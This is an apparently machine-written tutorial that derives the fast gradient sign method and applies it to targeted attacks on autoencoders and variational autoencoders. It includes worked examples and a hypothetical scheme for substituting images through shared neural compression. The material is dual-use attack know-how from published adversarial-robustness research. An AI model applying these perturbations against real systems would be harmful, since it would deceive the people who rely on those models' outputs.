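# The fast gradient sign method for targeted attacks on generative models

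## Autoencoders, adversarial inputs and what an attacker wants from them

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attacks a neural network by slightly changing its input. The attacker computes one gradient, which lists the effect of each input value on some measure of error. The attacker then moves every input value by the same small amount, up or down depending on the sign of its entry in the gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method as a way to make image classifiers give wrong labels that requires little computation.

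Researchers have since applied the same step to generative models, which produce images instead of labels, and in particular to autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it from that code. The attacker usually wants the autoencoder to turn a picture of one thing into a picture of something else, chosen in advance. The mathematics of the sign step is easy to adapt to this goal, but the step did poorly in early tests. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, tried both FGSM and a slower optimisation method against autoencoders, and the slower method gave much better results.

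### One loss, two gradients

A loss is a single number that measures how far a model's output is from the desired output. Goodfellow and colleagues write it as J(θ, x, y), where θ is the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), x is the input and y is the desired output. For a model that labels photographs, the loss falls as the model gives the right label a higher probability.

Training lowers the loss by changing the weights θ. The gradient with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. For each batch of examples, the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the input x instead. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per input value. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values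 per pixel, has 12,288 entries. Backpropagation, the standard method, computes both gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers of the network.

A linear model with two weights shows how the gradient used in training differs from the one used in an attack. Let the weights be w = (2, −1) and the input be x = (0.6, 0.2), so that the output is 2x₁ − x₂ = 1. If the desired output is 0 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is also 1. The gradient with respect to the weights is twice the error times the input, or (1.2, 0.4), while the gradient with respect to the input is twice the error times the weights, or (4, −2). Training would lower both weights, whereas an attacker who wants the output to fall towards 0 would lower the first input value and raise the second. The first value has twice the effect of the second, but FGSM does not use this information because it keeps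 only the signs of the gradient.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described such inputs for image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where a change almost too faint to see could alter the label. The change is called the perturbation and written δ, so the model receives x + δ instead of the original input x. Kos and colleagues also require that a person still recognise the altered picture as the kind of thing it was before. This excludes a pattern of random noise that a network confidently labels a cheetah, because it deceives nobody.

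An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only with the output the attacker chose. If the input is a handwritten 4 and the model classifies digits, an untargeted attacker has nine acceptable results and a targeted attacker has one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) treat the untargeted attack as a shortcut for running the targeted one against every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original. Some targets are easier to reach than others, so a success rate for targeted attacks means little without knowing how the targets were chosen. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. The original FGSM was untargeted because it raised the loss on the correct label without specifying which label should replace it.

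An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the input gradient. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has complete access to the network, including its architecture and all its parameters. They argue that this assumption is realistic as well as cautious, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute on its outputs, attack the substitute, and try the same altered inputs on the original. Earlier research had shown that these inputs often work on the original too.

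### Measuring a small change

"Slightly" needs a definition, and the usual one is a norm, a rule that turns the whole list of changes in δ into one size. Three norms matter for this subject. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The sum-of-absolute-values norm, ‖δ‖₁, adds up the changes with their signs removed. All three come from one formula, which Carlini and Wagner give as

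‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

with p = 1 for the sum of absolute values, p = 2 for the Euclidean norm, and the maximum norm as the limit when p grows without bound.

Take a grey image of four pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4), where 0 is black and 1 is white. An attacker might change every pixel a little or one pixel by more:

| Perturbation δ | Attacked image x + δ | Maximum | Euclidean | Sum of absolute values |
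|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (+0.2, 0, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two changes have the same Euclidean norm. The change to a single pixel has the larger maximum norm but the smaller sum of absolute values. FGSM limits the maximum norm. Its budget, ε, is the most that any one input value may change, and any number of values may change. With ε = 0.1, the change in the first row of the table is within budget and the change in the second is not.

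The gap between the norms widens with the size of the image. If an attacker changes each of the 12,288 values in a small colour image by 0.01, the maximum norm of the change is 0.01, but the Euclidean norm is about 1.1 and the sum of absolute values is about 123. Distortion figures from different experiments can therefore be compared only if they use the same norm and the same pixel scale.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the maximum norm because digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should not change its answer because of differences too small for the file format to store. In their best-known demonstration, against the image classifier GoogLeNet, they set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers.

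None of the norms measures what a person notices, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, so a small norm is at best a proxy for visual similarity. They leave the search for a better measure to others. In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) point out that shifting a picture slightly sideways can produce a large pixel-by-pixel error, although a viewer would hardly notice the shift.

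### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an input x into a shorter list of numbers, the latent vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an image, the reconstruction:

reconstruction = decoder(encoder(x)).

The training pictures need no labels, because the desired output is the input itself. The loss can be as simple as the Euclidean distance between input and output. For face pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, Kos and colleagues used a latent vector of 2,048 numbers, one for every six colour values in the picture. The small latent vector makes the model useful for compression. It also interests an attacker, because the decoder receives only z, not the original picture, so a change to x that moves z to the right place determines the output.

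The attacker's goal also changes because an autoencoder outputs a whole image rather than a class label, as Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) point out in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*. An attack can therefore partly succeed. The reconstruction may be a blur or a recognisable mixture of the original and the target, and there is no agreed threshold for success.

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, comes from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent vectors instead of a single one. In the usual version this is a bell curve for each latent dimension, so the encoder supplies a mean μ and a variance σ² for each. The model then draws z from these curves and hands it to the decoder. The training loss has two parts, the reconstruction error and a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution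 departs from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For one latent dimension the penalty is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 and positive everywhere else. It keeps the latent vectors of different images in the same neighbourhood, without large gaps between them. One can then pick a latent vector at random, decode it, and expect a plausible new image, which is why a VAE counts as a generative model and not merely as a compressor.

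A random draw gets in the way of gradients. If a program simply requests a random number from a bell curve with mean μ, no formula connects the number it receives to μ, and backpropagation has nothing to differentiate. Kingma and Welling considered a general-purpose estimate of the gradient that avoids the problem, and rejected it as impractical because its values scatter too widely. They rewrote the draw instead:

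z = μ + σξ,

where ξ is random noise from a standard bell curve. (Many authors write ε for this noise; ξ avoids a clash with the budget.) *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) presents the step as a change of variables. The distribution of ξ depends neither on the input nor on the encoder's weights, so everything that x contributes to z passes through μ and σ. Suppose μ = 0.3, σ = 0.1 and the noise happens to be −1.2. Then z = 0.18. Keep the same noise, raise μ by 0.05, and z rises by exactly 0.05. In general z changes at rate 1 with μ and at rate ξ with σ, and from there the ordinary chain rule leads back into the encoder.

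Training computes gradients along this route back to the weights. An attacker can continue back to the pixels, so the randomness inside a VAE does not prevent them from computing an input gradient. However, that gradient is specific to one draw of ξ, and the receiver may get a latent vector produced by another. An attacker can remove this uncertainty by setting ξ to zero and using z = μ, as Kos and colleagues did in their main tests.

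The VAE-GAN of Larsen and colleagues adds a third network to the VAE, a discriminator that learns to tell real images from generated ones, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN). It also replaces the pixel-by-pixel reconstruction error with a comparison of the discriminator's internal features, and it produces sharper images than a plain VAE.

The two architectures look alike to an attacker because the discriminator is not used after training. In both, an attacker can target the latent vector, the reconstruction, or a classifier that the attacker attaches to the latent vector. Many current image generators are built on latent diffusion models, which contain an encoder and a decoder of the same general kind.

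### The sender and the receiver

The benefit of fooling a model that reproduces its input is less obvious than that of fooling a classifier, so Kos and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker would gain from it. Two people exchange pictures over a network and share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes each picture and transmits only the latent vector, which the receiver decodes. The attacker cannot alter the transmitted data but can put a picture in front of the sender, for example on a web page. The sender, who likes pictures of kittens, finds an image that looks like a kitten, encodes it and sends the latent vector. The receiver's decoder then produces a different image chosen by the attacker, perhaps a request to pay money into a bank account.

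The sender and receiver can be the same person. Someone who stores compressed pictures on a disk and opens them a year later is open to the same substitution. Kos and colleagues also imagine a surveillance system that compresses its video before software analyses it, so the software would analyse footage the attacker has altered.

The attacker needs several things for this to work:

- a copy of the shared model, weights included;
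- some examples of the kind of image that should come out, though not the training set and not a large labelled collection;
- a model that can already reconstruct images of that kind well;
- a way to get the sender to choose the doctored picture.

The kitten example fits poorly with the requirement that the model already reconstruct such images well. A VAE trained only on kittens has no latent vector that decodes into a legible payment request, so the shared model would have to cover far more than the sender's favourite subject. A smaller substitution is more plausible, such as the one Kos and colleagues mention, in which an attacker keeps a handwritten digit the same but changes its style to aid forgery. The scheme also depends on the sender's trust, because the sender holds the full model and could expose the switch by decoding the latent vector before transmitting it. If the doctored picture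 is saved as an ordinary 8-bit file, rounding can also erase changes smaller than one step of the pixel scale.

The scenario is hypothetical. Kos and colleagues offered it as a motive for their experiments, which used standard collections of digits and faces. They did not attack the neural compression schemes that other researchers had by then proposed. Part of the scenario has since become real. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues, 2024) describes JPEG AI as the first standard for end-to-end neural image compression. An encoder produces a latent representation, the codec rounds it and packs it into bits, and a decoder rebuilds the picture. The researchers attacked it in white-box laboratory tests, partly because compression itself tends to remove the weaker perturbations that an attacker without the weights can produce. They sought perturbations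 that either made the decoded picture as unlike the original as possible or increased the size of the compressed file. They did not try to substitute a chosen image, so their work does not show that an attacker could send a picture of a kitten and have it decoded as a bank request.

An attacker may want a generative model to replace the correct output with a chosen image. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, also list two less specific goals, which are poor-quality output and output that merely differs from what the model should have produced. They call such attacks on a finished model evasion attacks, and distinguish them from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the training procedure. FGSM, as used against autoencoders, is an evasion attack.

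The ideas behind the scenario developed over a little more than three years. Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper on adversarial examples in December 2013, the same month that Kingma and Welling introduced the VAE. Early methods searched for adversarial examples with a slow iterative optimiser. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step based on the sign of the gradient. Two groups published the first attacks on autoencoders at nearly the same time, in 2016 and 2017. Tabacof and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier attempt to attack autoencoders. Kos and colleagues made a similar claim for generative models in general, and added in a footnote that their early drafts had appeared shortly before Tabacof's paper.

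## The targeted attack as an optimisation problem

A targeted attacker wants the smallest change to the input that produces the target output. FGSM instead finds the change within a fixed size limit that most reduces a linear approximation of the loss. This problem is easier to solve, but each way it differs from the attacker's problem can cause the method to fail.

### The exact goal

For a classifier f and a target label y_t, the attacker's problem is to

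minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = y_t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every input value i.

This is the minimum-distortion form, which Szegedy and colleagues posed with the Euclidean norm. The bounds on xᵢ + δᵢ keep every pixel value valid.

For a generative model G, somebody or something has to decide what the output image shows. Kos and colleagues write this judge as ORACLE and assume that it reliably tells images of the target class from all others. The condition becomes

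ORACLE(G(x + δ)) = y_t,

where, for an autoencoder, G(x + δ) is the reconstruction of the attacked input. An attacker who needs only one doctored picture can be the judge, looking through the results and keeping the best. An attacker who needs thousands has to train a classifier for the job, and that classifier will make mistakes of its own.

The condition is hard to work with because the judge's verdict has no useful gradient. If the judge rejects a reconstruction and the attacker then raises one pixel of the input by 0.001, the judge will almost certainly reject the new reconstruction too. The verdict stays the same, so its derivative with respect to that pixel is zero, as are the derivatives for all the other pixels. The derivative does not exist at the point where the verdict flips.

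*On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) defines a loss that equals −1 if the classifier returns the target label and 1 otherwise. Minimising such a function directly requires a combinatorial search, which *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) describes as almost impossible with so many input values. For attackers who see only labels, that paper uses a continuous objective instead. An attacker who has the weights can use the numbers from which the model computes its output to build a loss J(x + δ, t) that falls as the output approaches the target t. The target may be a label, an image or a latent vector, and the notation omits the fixed weights θ.

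### The penalty form and the budget form

The attacker now has two quantities to keep low, the loss and the size of the change, and lowering one usually raises the other. In the penalty form, the attacker adds them together:

minimise λ‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t), with valid pixel values.

In the budget form, the attacker limits one and minimises the other:

minimise J(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, with valid pixel values.

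Together, the two limits in the budget form restrict each input value to one interval. With ε = 0.05, a pixel at 0.03 may take any value from 0 to 0.08.

In the penalty form, the attacker fixes λ, which sets the trade-off between distortion and loss, and the search determines the size of the perturbation. The budget form instead fixes ε, the largest permitted change, but not how far the loss will fall. Neither form guarantees that the judge will accept the result, so the attacker has to check it and may have to try another λ or ε.

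A budget is easier to interpret than a penalty constant. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.02 is about five steps of an 8-bit image, whatever the model, whereas the meaning of λ = 1 depends on the units of the loss. Kos and colleagues used λ = 0.001 to attack handwritten digits through a classifier's loss, 1 to attack the same digits through the latent vector, and 10 to attack photographs of house numbers through the latent vector. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same complaint about penalty constants in neural network training, and argue that a poorly chosen constant makes the programmer solve the wrong problem.

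Papers also differ on which term the constant multiplies. Szegedy et al., Kos et al. and Tabacof et al. multiply the distortion by it, as above. Carlini and Wagner multiply the loss instead and call the constant c, so a large c has the same effect as a small λ.

When the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, λ and ε are two ways of specifying the same solutions. Take a single black pixel, so that δ can only be positive, and let the loss be (1 − δ)². With a budget ε below 1, the best choice is δ = ε. With a penalty λ below 2, setting the derivative of λδ + (1 − δ)² to zero gives δ = 1 − λ/2. The two agree when

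λ = 2(1 − ε),

so a budget of 0.25 corresponds to λ = 1.5. A smaller budget corresponds to a larger λ. In general, λ is the rate at which the lowest attainable loss falls as the budget grows. The match requires the same norm in both forms: a λ on the Euclidean norm, as in the experiments of Kos and colleagues, has no exact counterpart among budgets on the maximum norm.

### A loss with two valleys

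The loss of a neural network is not convex in general, so the correspondence can fail. In the example of the single black pixel, the loss might instead have a shallow valley at δ = 0.1 and a deep one at δ = 0.3. It is linear between the points in the table and rises beyond 0.3. If the judge accepts the output once the loss is 0.5 or less, the smallest successful change is 0.25.

| Change δ | Loss | Loss + 1·δ | Loss + 3·δ | Loss + 5·δ |
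|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

In the budget form, ε = 0.25 gives the right answer. An attacker who does not know this value can search for it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares 102 implementations of attacks on classifiers, starts such a search at ε = 1/255. It doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds, and then bisects between them.

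No value of λ gives δ = 0.25. For λ below 3, the lowest total is at δ = 0.3, which succeeds but changes the pixel more than necessary. For λ above 3, it is at δ = 0, which leaves the pixel unchanged. At λ = 3, the two tie. A string stretched tightly beneath the graph of the loss would run straight from δ = 0 to δ = 0.3, and the penalty form can reach only points where the graph touches the string. Ramirez and colleagues give the general rule and an example with smooth curves in which every penalty constant also leads to one end of the range or the other.

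Carlini and Wagner state that the penalty form is equivalent to the constrained problem for some value of c. This is not always true if the loss keeps falling after the attack succeeds, but their preferred loss stops at zero on success. Clipping the two-valley loss in the same way, to max(J − 0.5, 0), fixes the example. With c = 1, the sum of distortion and clipped loss is 0.5 at δ = 0, 0.4 at δ = 0.1, 0.25 at δ = 0.25 and 0.3 at δ = 0.3, so the minimum is now correctly at δ = 0.25. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties of this kind, which are zero unless a requirement is violated, from their criticism. However, clipping requires a threshold for success, and there is no agreed threshold for reconstructions.

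The results in the table also depend on the attacker finding the lowest total. A program that starts at δ = 0 and moves downhill in small steps will not find it. With λ = 1, it stops at the local minimum at δ = 0.1, where the total is 0.9, and never reaches δ = 0.3, where the total is 0.4.

### The slow solvers

Szegedy and colleagues solved the penalty form with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. L-BFGS uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it choose better directions and step lengths than plain downhill steps. The box constraint keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The attacker runs the optimiser to completion for one value of the constant, checks the label, and repeats with other values until the change to the image is as small as the method can make it. They describe this as a line search for the smallest constant that works, but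 when the constant multiplies the distortion, the largest successful value gives the smallest change. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), mentions a later version that used binary search. Szegedy and colleagues note that their procedure would be exact for a convex loss but is an approximation for neural networks.

Carlini and Wagner used Adam, an optimiser that people more often use to train networks. Adam keeps running averages of each gradient entry and of its square, and uses them to set a separate step size for every input value. It has no built-in way to respect pixel bounds, and clipping the picture after each step interferes with the running averages. Carlini and Wagner therefore optimised a new variable w with

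xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid pixel.

To compare candidate losses, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 steps of binary search over c, with 10,000 Adam iterations at each step. This required 200,000 gradients per attacked image, while FGSM needs one. Many of these iterations were a safety margin, since in 92 per cent of cases Adam came within 5 per cent of its final result in the first 1,000.

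The choice of loss made a large difference. Several losses based on the classifier's final probabilities failed on many images, while the margin between its raw scores, known as logits, succeeded on all of them. Carlini and Wagner explain that probabilities barely respond to small changes near the original image. For one such loss, they measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when it makes the loss outweigh the distortion term.

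Speed mattered to Goodfellow and colleagues because they wanted to train classifiers on adversarial examples. L-BFGS found such examples reliably, but training constantly needs new ones, and running a full optimisation for each was impractical. In a benchmark, Cinà and colleagues scored attacks on how close their perturbations came to the smallest found by any tested attack, with 100 as a perfect score. On small colour photographs under the maximum norm, FGSM scored 62.9 and took 7.9 seconds, including the search over budgets. The best attack, which was iterative, scored 97.6 and took 626 seconds. All of these attacks were untargeted and aimed at classifiers, so the scores are weak evidence of how the methods perform on autoencoders.

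### Three replacements

FGSM simplifies the exact goal by replacing the judge with a loss, the search for the smallest change with a budget on the size of the change, and the loss with its linearisation.

A low loss does not guarantee a successful attack. Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the attacker minimises cross-entropy, which for a targeted attack is −log of the target's probability. One perturbation gives the target a probability of 0.45 and the original label 0.55. Another gives the target 0.20 and each of the nine other labels about 0.09. The attacker will choose the first because it has the lower loss (0.80 against 1.61), but only the second makes the classifier return the target.

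Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, describe the same fault in untargeted attacks, where the attacker raises the loss on the correct label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with two input values and three classes where the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy leaves the label unchanged, although another perturbation within the same budget changes it. Attacks on classifiers can avoid this fault by using the margin between the scores of two labels instead. Robey and colleagues prove that maximising this margin over all wrong labels finds an adversarial example whenever one exists within the budget. The proof assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, which no gradient method can guarantee for a neural network.

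An attack on a generative model can also reach a low loss without producing the target image, because the loss may not measure the output image. Kos and colleagues attacked images of handwritten digits using a classifier attached to the latent vector. The classifier assigned every attacked input to the target class, but many of the reconstructions did not show the target digit. They suggest that the classifier is sometimes confident about latent vectors unlike any in its training data, from which the decoder cannot produce a plausible image.

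An attacker who sets a budget ε instead of searching for the smallest change may make it too small for any permitted perturbation to succeed, or so large that the picture changes more than necessary. Tabacof and colleagues tried a maximum-norm budget on autoencoders and found it too restrictive, since the reconstructions remained visibly different from the targets. They returned to the penalty form, running it with 100 values of the constant from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰, because they had no yes-or-no test of success on which to base a choice.

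**A linearisation for the loss.** The attacker measures the slope of the loss at the original input and assumes that it is the same everywhere within the budget. In the two-valley example, the loss starts at 1.0 and falls at a rate of 2, so its linearisation is 1 − 2δ. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker would use all of it and expect a loss of 0.6, but the actual loss there is 0.9, which is higher than at half the distance. With a budget of 0.3, the same method happens to reach the deep valley, where the loss is 0.1 instead of the predicted 0.4. The linearisation is unreliable, but the attacker can solve the linearised problem without a search, using only the signs of a single gradient.

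## How the sign step is derived

Once the attacker has chosen a target t and a budget ε, the loss J(x + δ, t) depends only on the perturbation δ, so we can write it as ℓ(x + δ). Let g be the gradient of ℓ with respect to the input at the original image x. Its entry gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as input value i increases.

### From the loss to the signs

The linearisation of the loss is

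ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

For a smooth loss, its error is of order ε², so halving a small budget cuts the error to about a quarter.

The expansion is in the input x, with the weights θ held constant. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper wrongly describes it as linearising the cost "around the current value of θ". An expansion in θ would predict the effect of a small change to the weights, which is what training needs. Their formula is correct because it uses the gradient with respect to x, but the wording has spread. A widely read survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), also places the gradient around the current value of the model parameters.

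Since ℓ(x) does not depend on δ, the attacker's problem becomes

minimise g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Each δᵢ appears in one term of the sum and in one constraint, so the problem splits into n separate problems with one unknown each. If gᵢ is positive, the term gᵢδᵢ is lowest when δᵢ = −ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is lowest when δᵢ = +ε. The term equals −ε|gᵢ| in both cases. Putting the coordinates back together gives

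δ = −ε sign(g),

and a predicted decrease in the loss of

ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁.

The size of gᵢ affects how far the loss should fall but not the best value of δᵢ. The maximum norm limits the change to each input value separately, so leaving an unimportant pixel unchanged does not allow a larger change elsewhere. The attacker therefore does best to change every input value by the maximum amount allowed.

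### Why no other step does better

Hölder's inequality confirms the result without splitting the problem. For these two norms it states that |g·δ| ≤ ‖g‖₁‖δ‖∞, and the proof is short:

g·δ ≥ −(|g₁||δ₁| + … + |gₙ||δₙ|) ≥ −‖δ‖∞(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) ≥ −ε‖g‖₁.

Each product gᵢδᵢ is at least −|gᵢ||δᵢ|, and each |δᵢ| is at most the largest of them, which is at most the budget ε. So no permitted perturbation can lower the linearised loss by more than ε‖g‖₁, and the sign step lowers it by exactly that much.

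Any perturbation that does equally well must match the sign step wherever gᵢ is not zero, so the sign step is the only solution if no entry of the gradient is zero. Where gᵢ = 0, every value of δᵢ from −ε to ε gives the same linearised loss. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) and *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) both define sign(0) as 0, which leaves the pixel unchanged. This is sensible because changing the pixel would add distortion for no predicted gain. However, a gradient entry of even one billionth changes the pixel by the full ε.

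The same argument works for other norms of δ. Every norm has a dual norm, written ‖g‖\*, which is the largest value of g·v over all vectors v whose original norm is at most 1. If the chosen norm of δ is at most ε, the largest predicted decrease is ε‖g‖\*. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derives the corresponding increase for untargeted attacks from this definition, for any norm.

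FGSM is also a special case of the Frank-Wolfe method, an older optimisation procedure. Each iteration of that method linearises the objective, finds the permitted point where the linear function is lowest, and moves part of the way towards it. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) shows that a single iteration that starts from the original image and moves all the way to that point gives the FGSM step.

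### How the norm decides the step

Lyu and colleagues derive one formula for the best linear step under every p-norm with p above 1. With a minus sign for a loss the attacker wants to lower, it is

δᵢ = −ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖\*)^(1/(p−1)).

Under the Euclidean norm, p = 2 and the exponent is 1, so the step is −εg/‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length ε. As p approaches infinity, the exponent falls to 0, every bracket becomes 1, and only the signs remain. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without bound and every entry except the largest shrinks to 0. An attacker limited by the sum of absolute changes should therefore change only the input value with the largest |gᵢ|. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) tabulates the three results.

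For a four-pixel image with g = (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6) and ε = 0.1, the sign step changes the pixels by (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1), and its predicted decrease is 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18. The table compares this step with three alternatives, ignoring the limits on pixel values for now.

| Step | Perturbation δ | Maximum | Euclidean | Sum of absolute values | Predicted decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
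| Proportional to g, same largest entry | (−0.1, +0.0375, −0.0125, +0.075) | 0.1 | 0.131 | 0.225 | 0.1375 |
| Best step of the same Euclidean length | (−0.153, +0.057, −0.019, +0.114) | 0.153 | 0.2 | 0.343 | 0.210 |
| Best step with the same sum | (−0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

The sign step has the largest predicted decrease of the steps that stay within the budget of 0.1. The proportional step changes only the first pixel by the full 0.1. The other two steps have larger predicted decreases, but they change the first pixel by more than 0.1.

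At equal Euclidean length, the sign step achieves 0.18/0.210, or about 86 per cent, of the best predicted decrease. This ratio is the cosine of the angle between the sign step and the negative gradient, which *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) identifies as the key factor in how much a step of given length changes the loss. It equals ‖g‖₁/(√n‖g‖₂) when no entry of the gradient is zero. If all entries have the same magnitude, the ratio is 1 and the two steps coincide. If one entry dwarfs the rest, the ratio falls almost to 1/√n, which is below 1 per cent for a picture with 12,288 values. Most of the step's Euclidean length then comes from changes to pixels that hardly affect the loss.

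*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) compared the sign step with the rescaled gradient of the same loss on a classifier of handwritten digits. The steps had equal Euclidean length, from 0 to 4, and the sign step reduced accuracy significantly less. This comparison favored the rescaled gradient, which is the best step for a Euclidean budget when the loss is treated as linear. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) measured seven untargeted attacks in the maximum and Euclidean norms. On every model, repeated sign steps did best under the maximum norm, and repeated Euclidean steps did best under the Euclidean norm.

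A formula that omits the sign function therefore describes a different attack. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) gives the FGSM formula as x + ε∇J instead of x + ε sign(∇J), although its text correctly explains that FGSM linearises the cost around the input. With the gradient above and ε = 0.1, the printed formula changes the four pixels by 0.08, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.06, ignoring direction. If the loss is multiplied by 1,000, for example by summing over pixels instead of averaging, these changes become 1,000 times larger and ε no longer limits their size, while the sign step stays the same. The survey *Adversarial Examples* lists an attack that does use the raw gradient, called Fast Gradient Value, and notes that it places no constraint on individual pixels.

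### Keeping the pixels valid

The sign step can push a pixel below 0 or above 1. The usual remedy is to clip it, replacing any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. The clipped step is still optimal for the linearised problem.

With both limits in force, δᵢ must lie between max(−ε, −xᵢ) and min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). Each coordinate still has its own interval, so the problem can still be solved one coordinate at a time. The linear term gᵢδᵢ is lowest at the lower end of the interval if gᵢ is positive and at the upper end if gᵢ is negative. Clipping xᵢ − ε sign(gᵢ) to the range from 0 to 1 gives the pixel value for that choice of δᵢ.

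Suppose the four pixels start at (0.04, 0.5, 0.7, 0.95), with the same gradient and budget as before. The unclipped step gives (−0.06, 0.6, 0.6, 1.05), which clipping turns into (0, 0.6, 0.6, 1). The perturbation is now (−0.04, +0.1, −0.1, +0.05), and the predicted decrease is

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.102.

The attacker loses almost half of the predicted 0.18, but no valid image within the budget would do better. The shortfall can be larger for handwritten digits, where most pixels are close to pure black or pure white. If the step would darken a pixel that is already black, that pixel contributes nothing.

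A clipped step may no longer be optimal when the pixels share a budget. Suppose the absolute changes to the same image can sum to at most 0.4. The unclipped step would lower the first pixel by 0.4, but clipping reduces this to 0.04, for a predicted decrease of only 0.032. Croce and Hein (2021) derive the correct step in *Mind the Box*. The attacker ranks the input values by |gᵢ|, moves the top-ranked one to its limit, and continues down the ranking until the budget runs out. Here that means lowering the first pixel by 0.04, raising the fourth by 0.05 and raising the second by the remaining 0.31, for a predicted decrease of 0.155. A Euclidean budget has the same problem, because any part of it that clipping frees could go to other pixels.

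### Plus for the true label, minus for a target

The formula appears in the literature with both signs:

- x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)) raises the loss on the true label y;
- x − ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)) lowers the loss on a target t that the attacker has chosen.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the version with the plus sign. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give both versions and call the one with the minus sign the one-step target class method. They suggest using either a random class or the model's least likely class as the target. Carlini and Wagner present only the minus version and call it the fast gradient sign method. The minus version also passes the target label to the loss instead of the true label, so a programmer who changes only the label will raise the loss on the target, and one who changes only the sign will help the model recognise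 the true class.

Huang and colleagues set out to minimise the probability of the true label, but they omit a minus sign, so their printed steps follow that probability's gradient upwards and would raise it.

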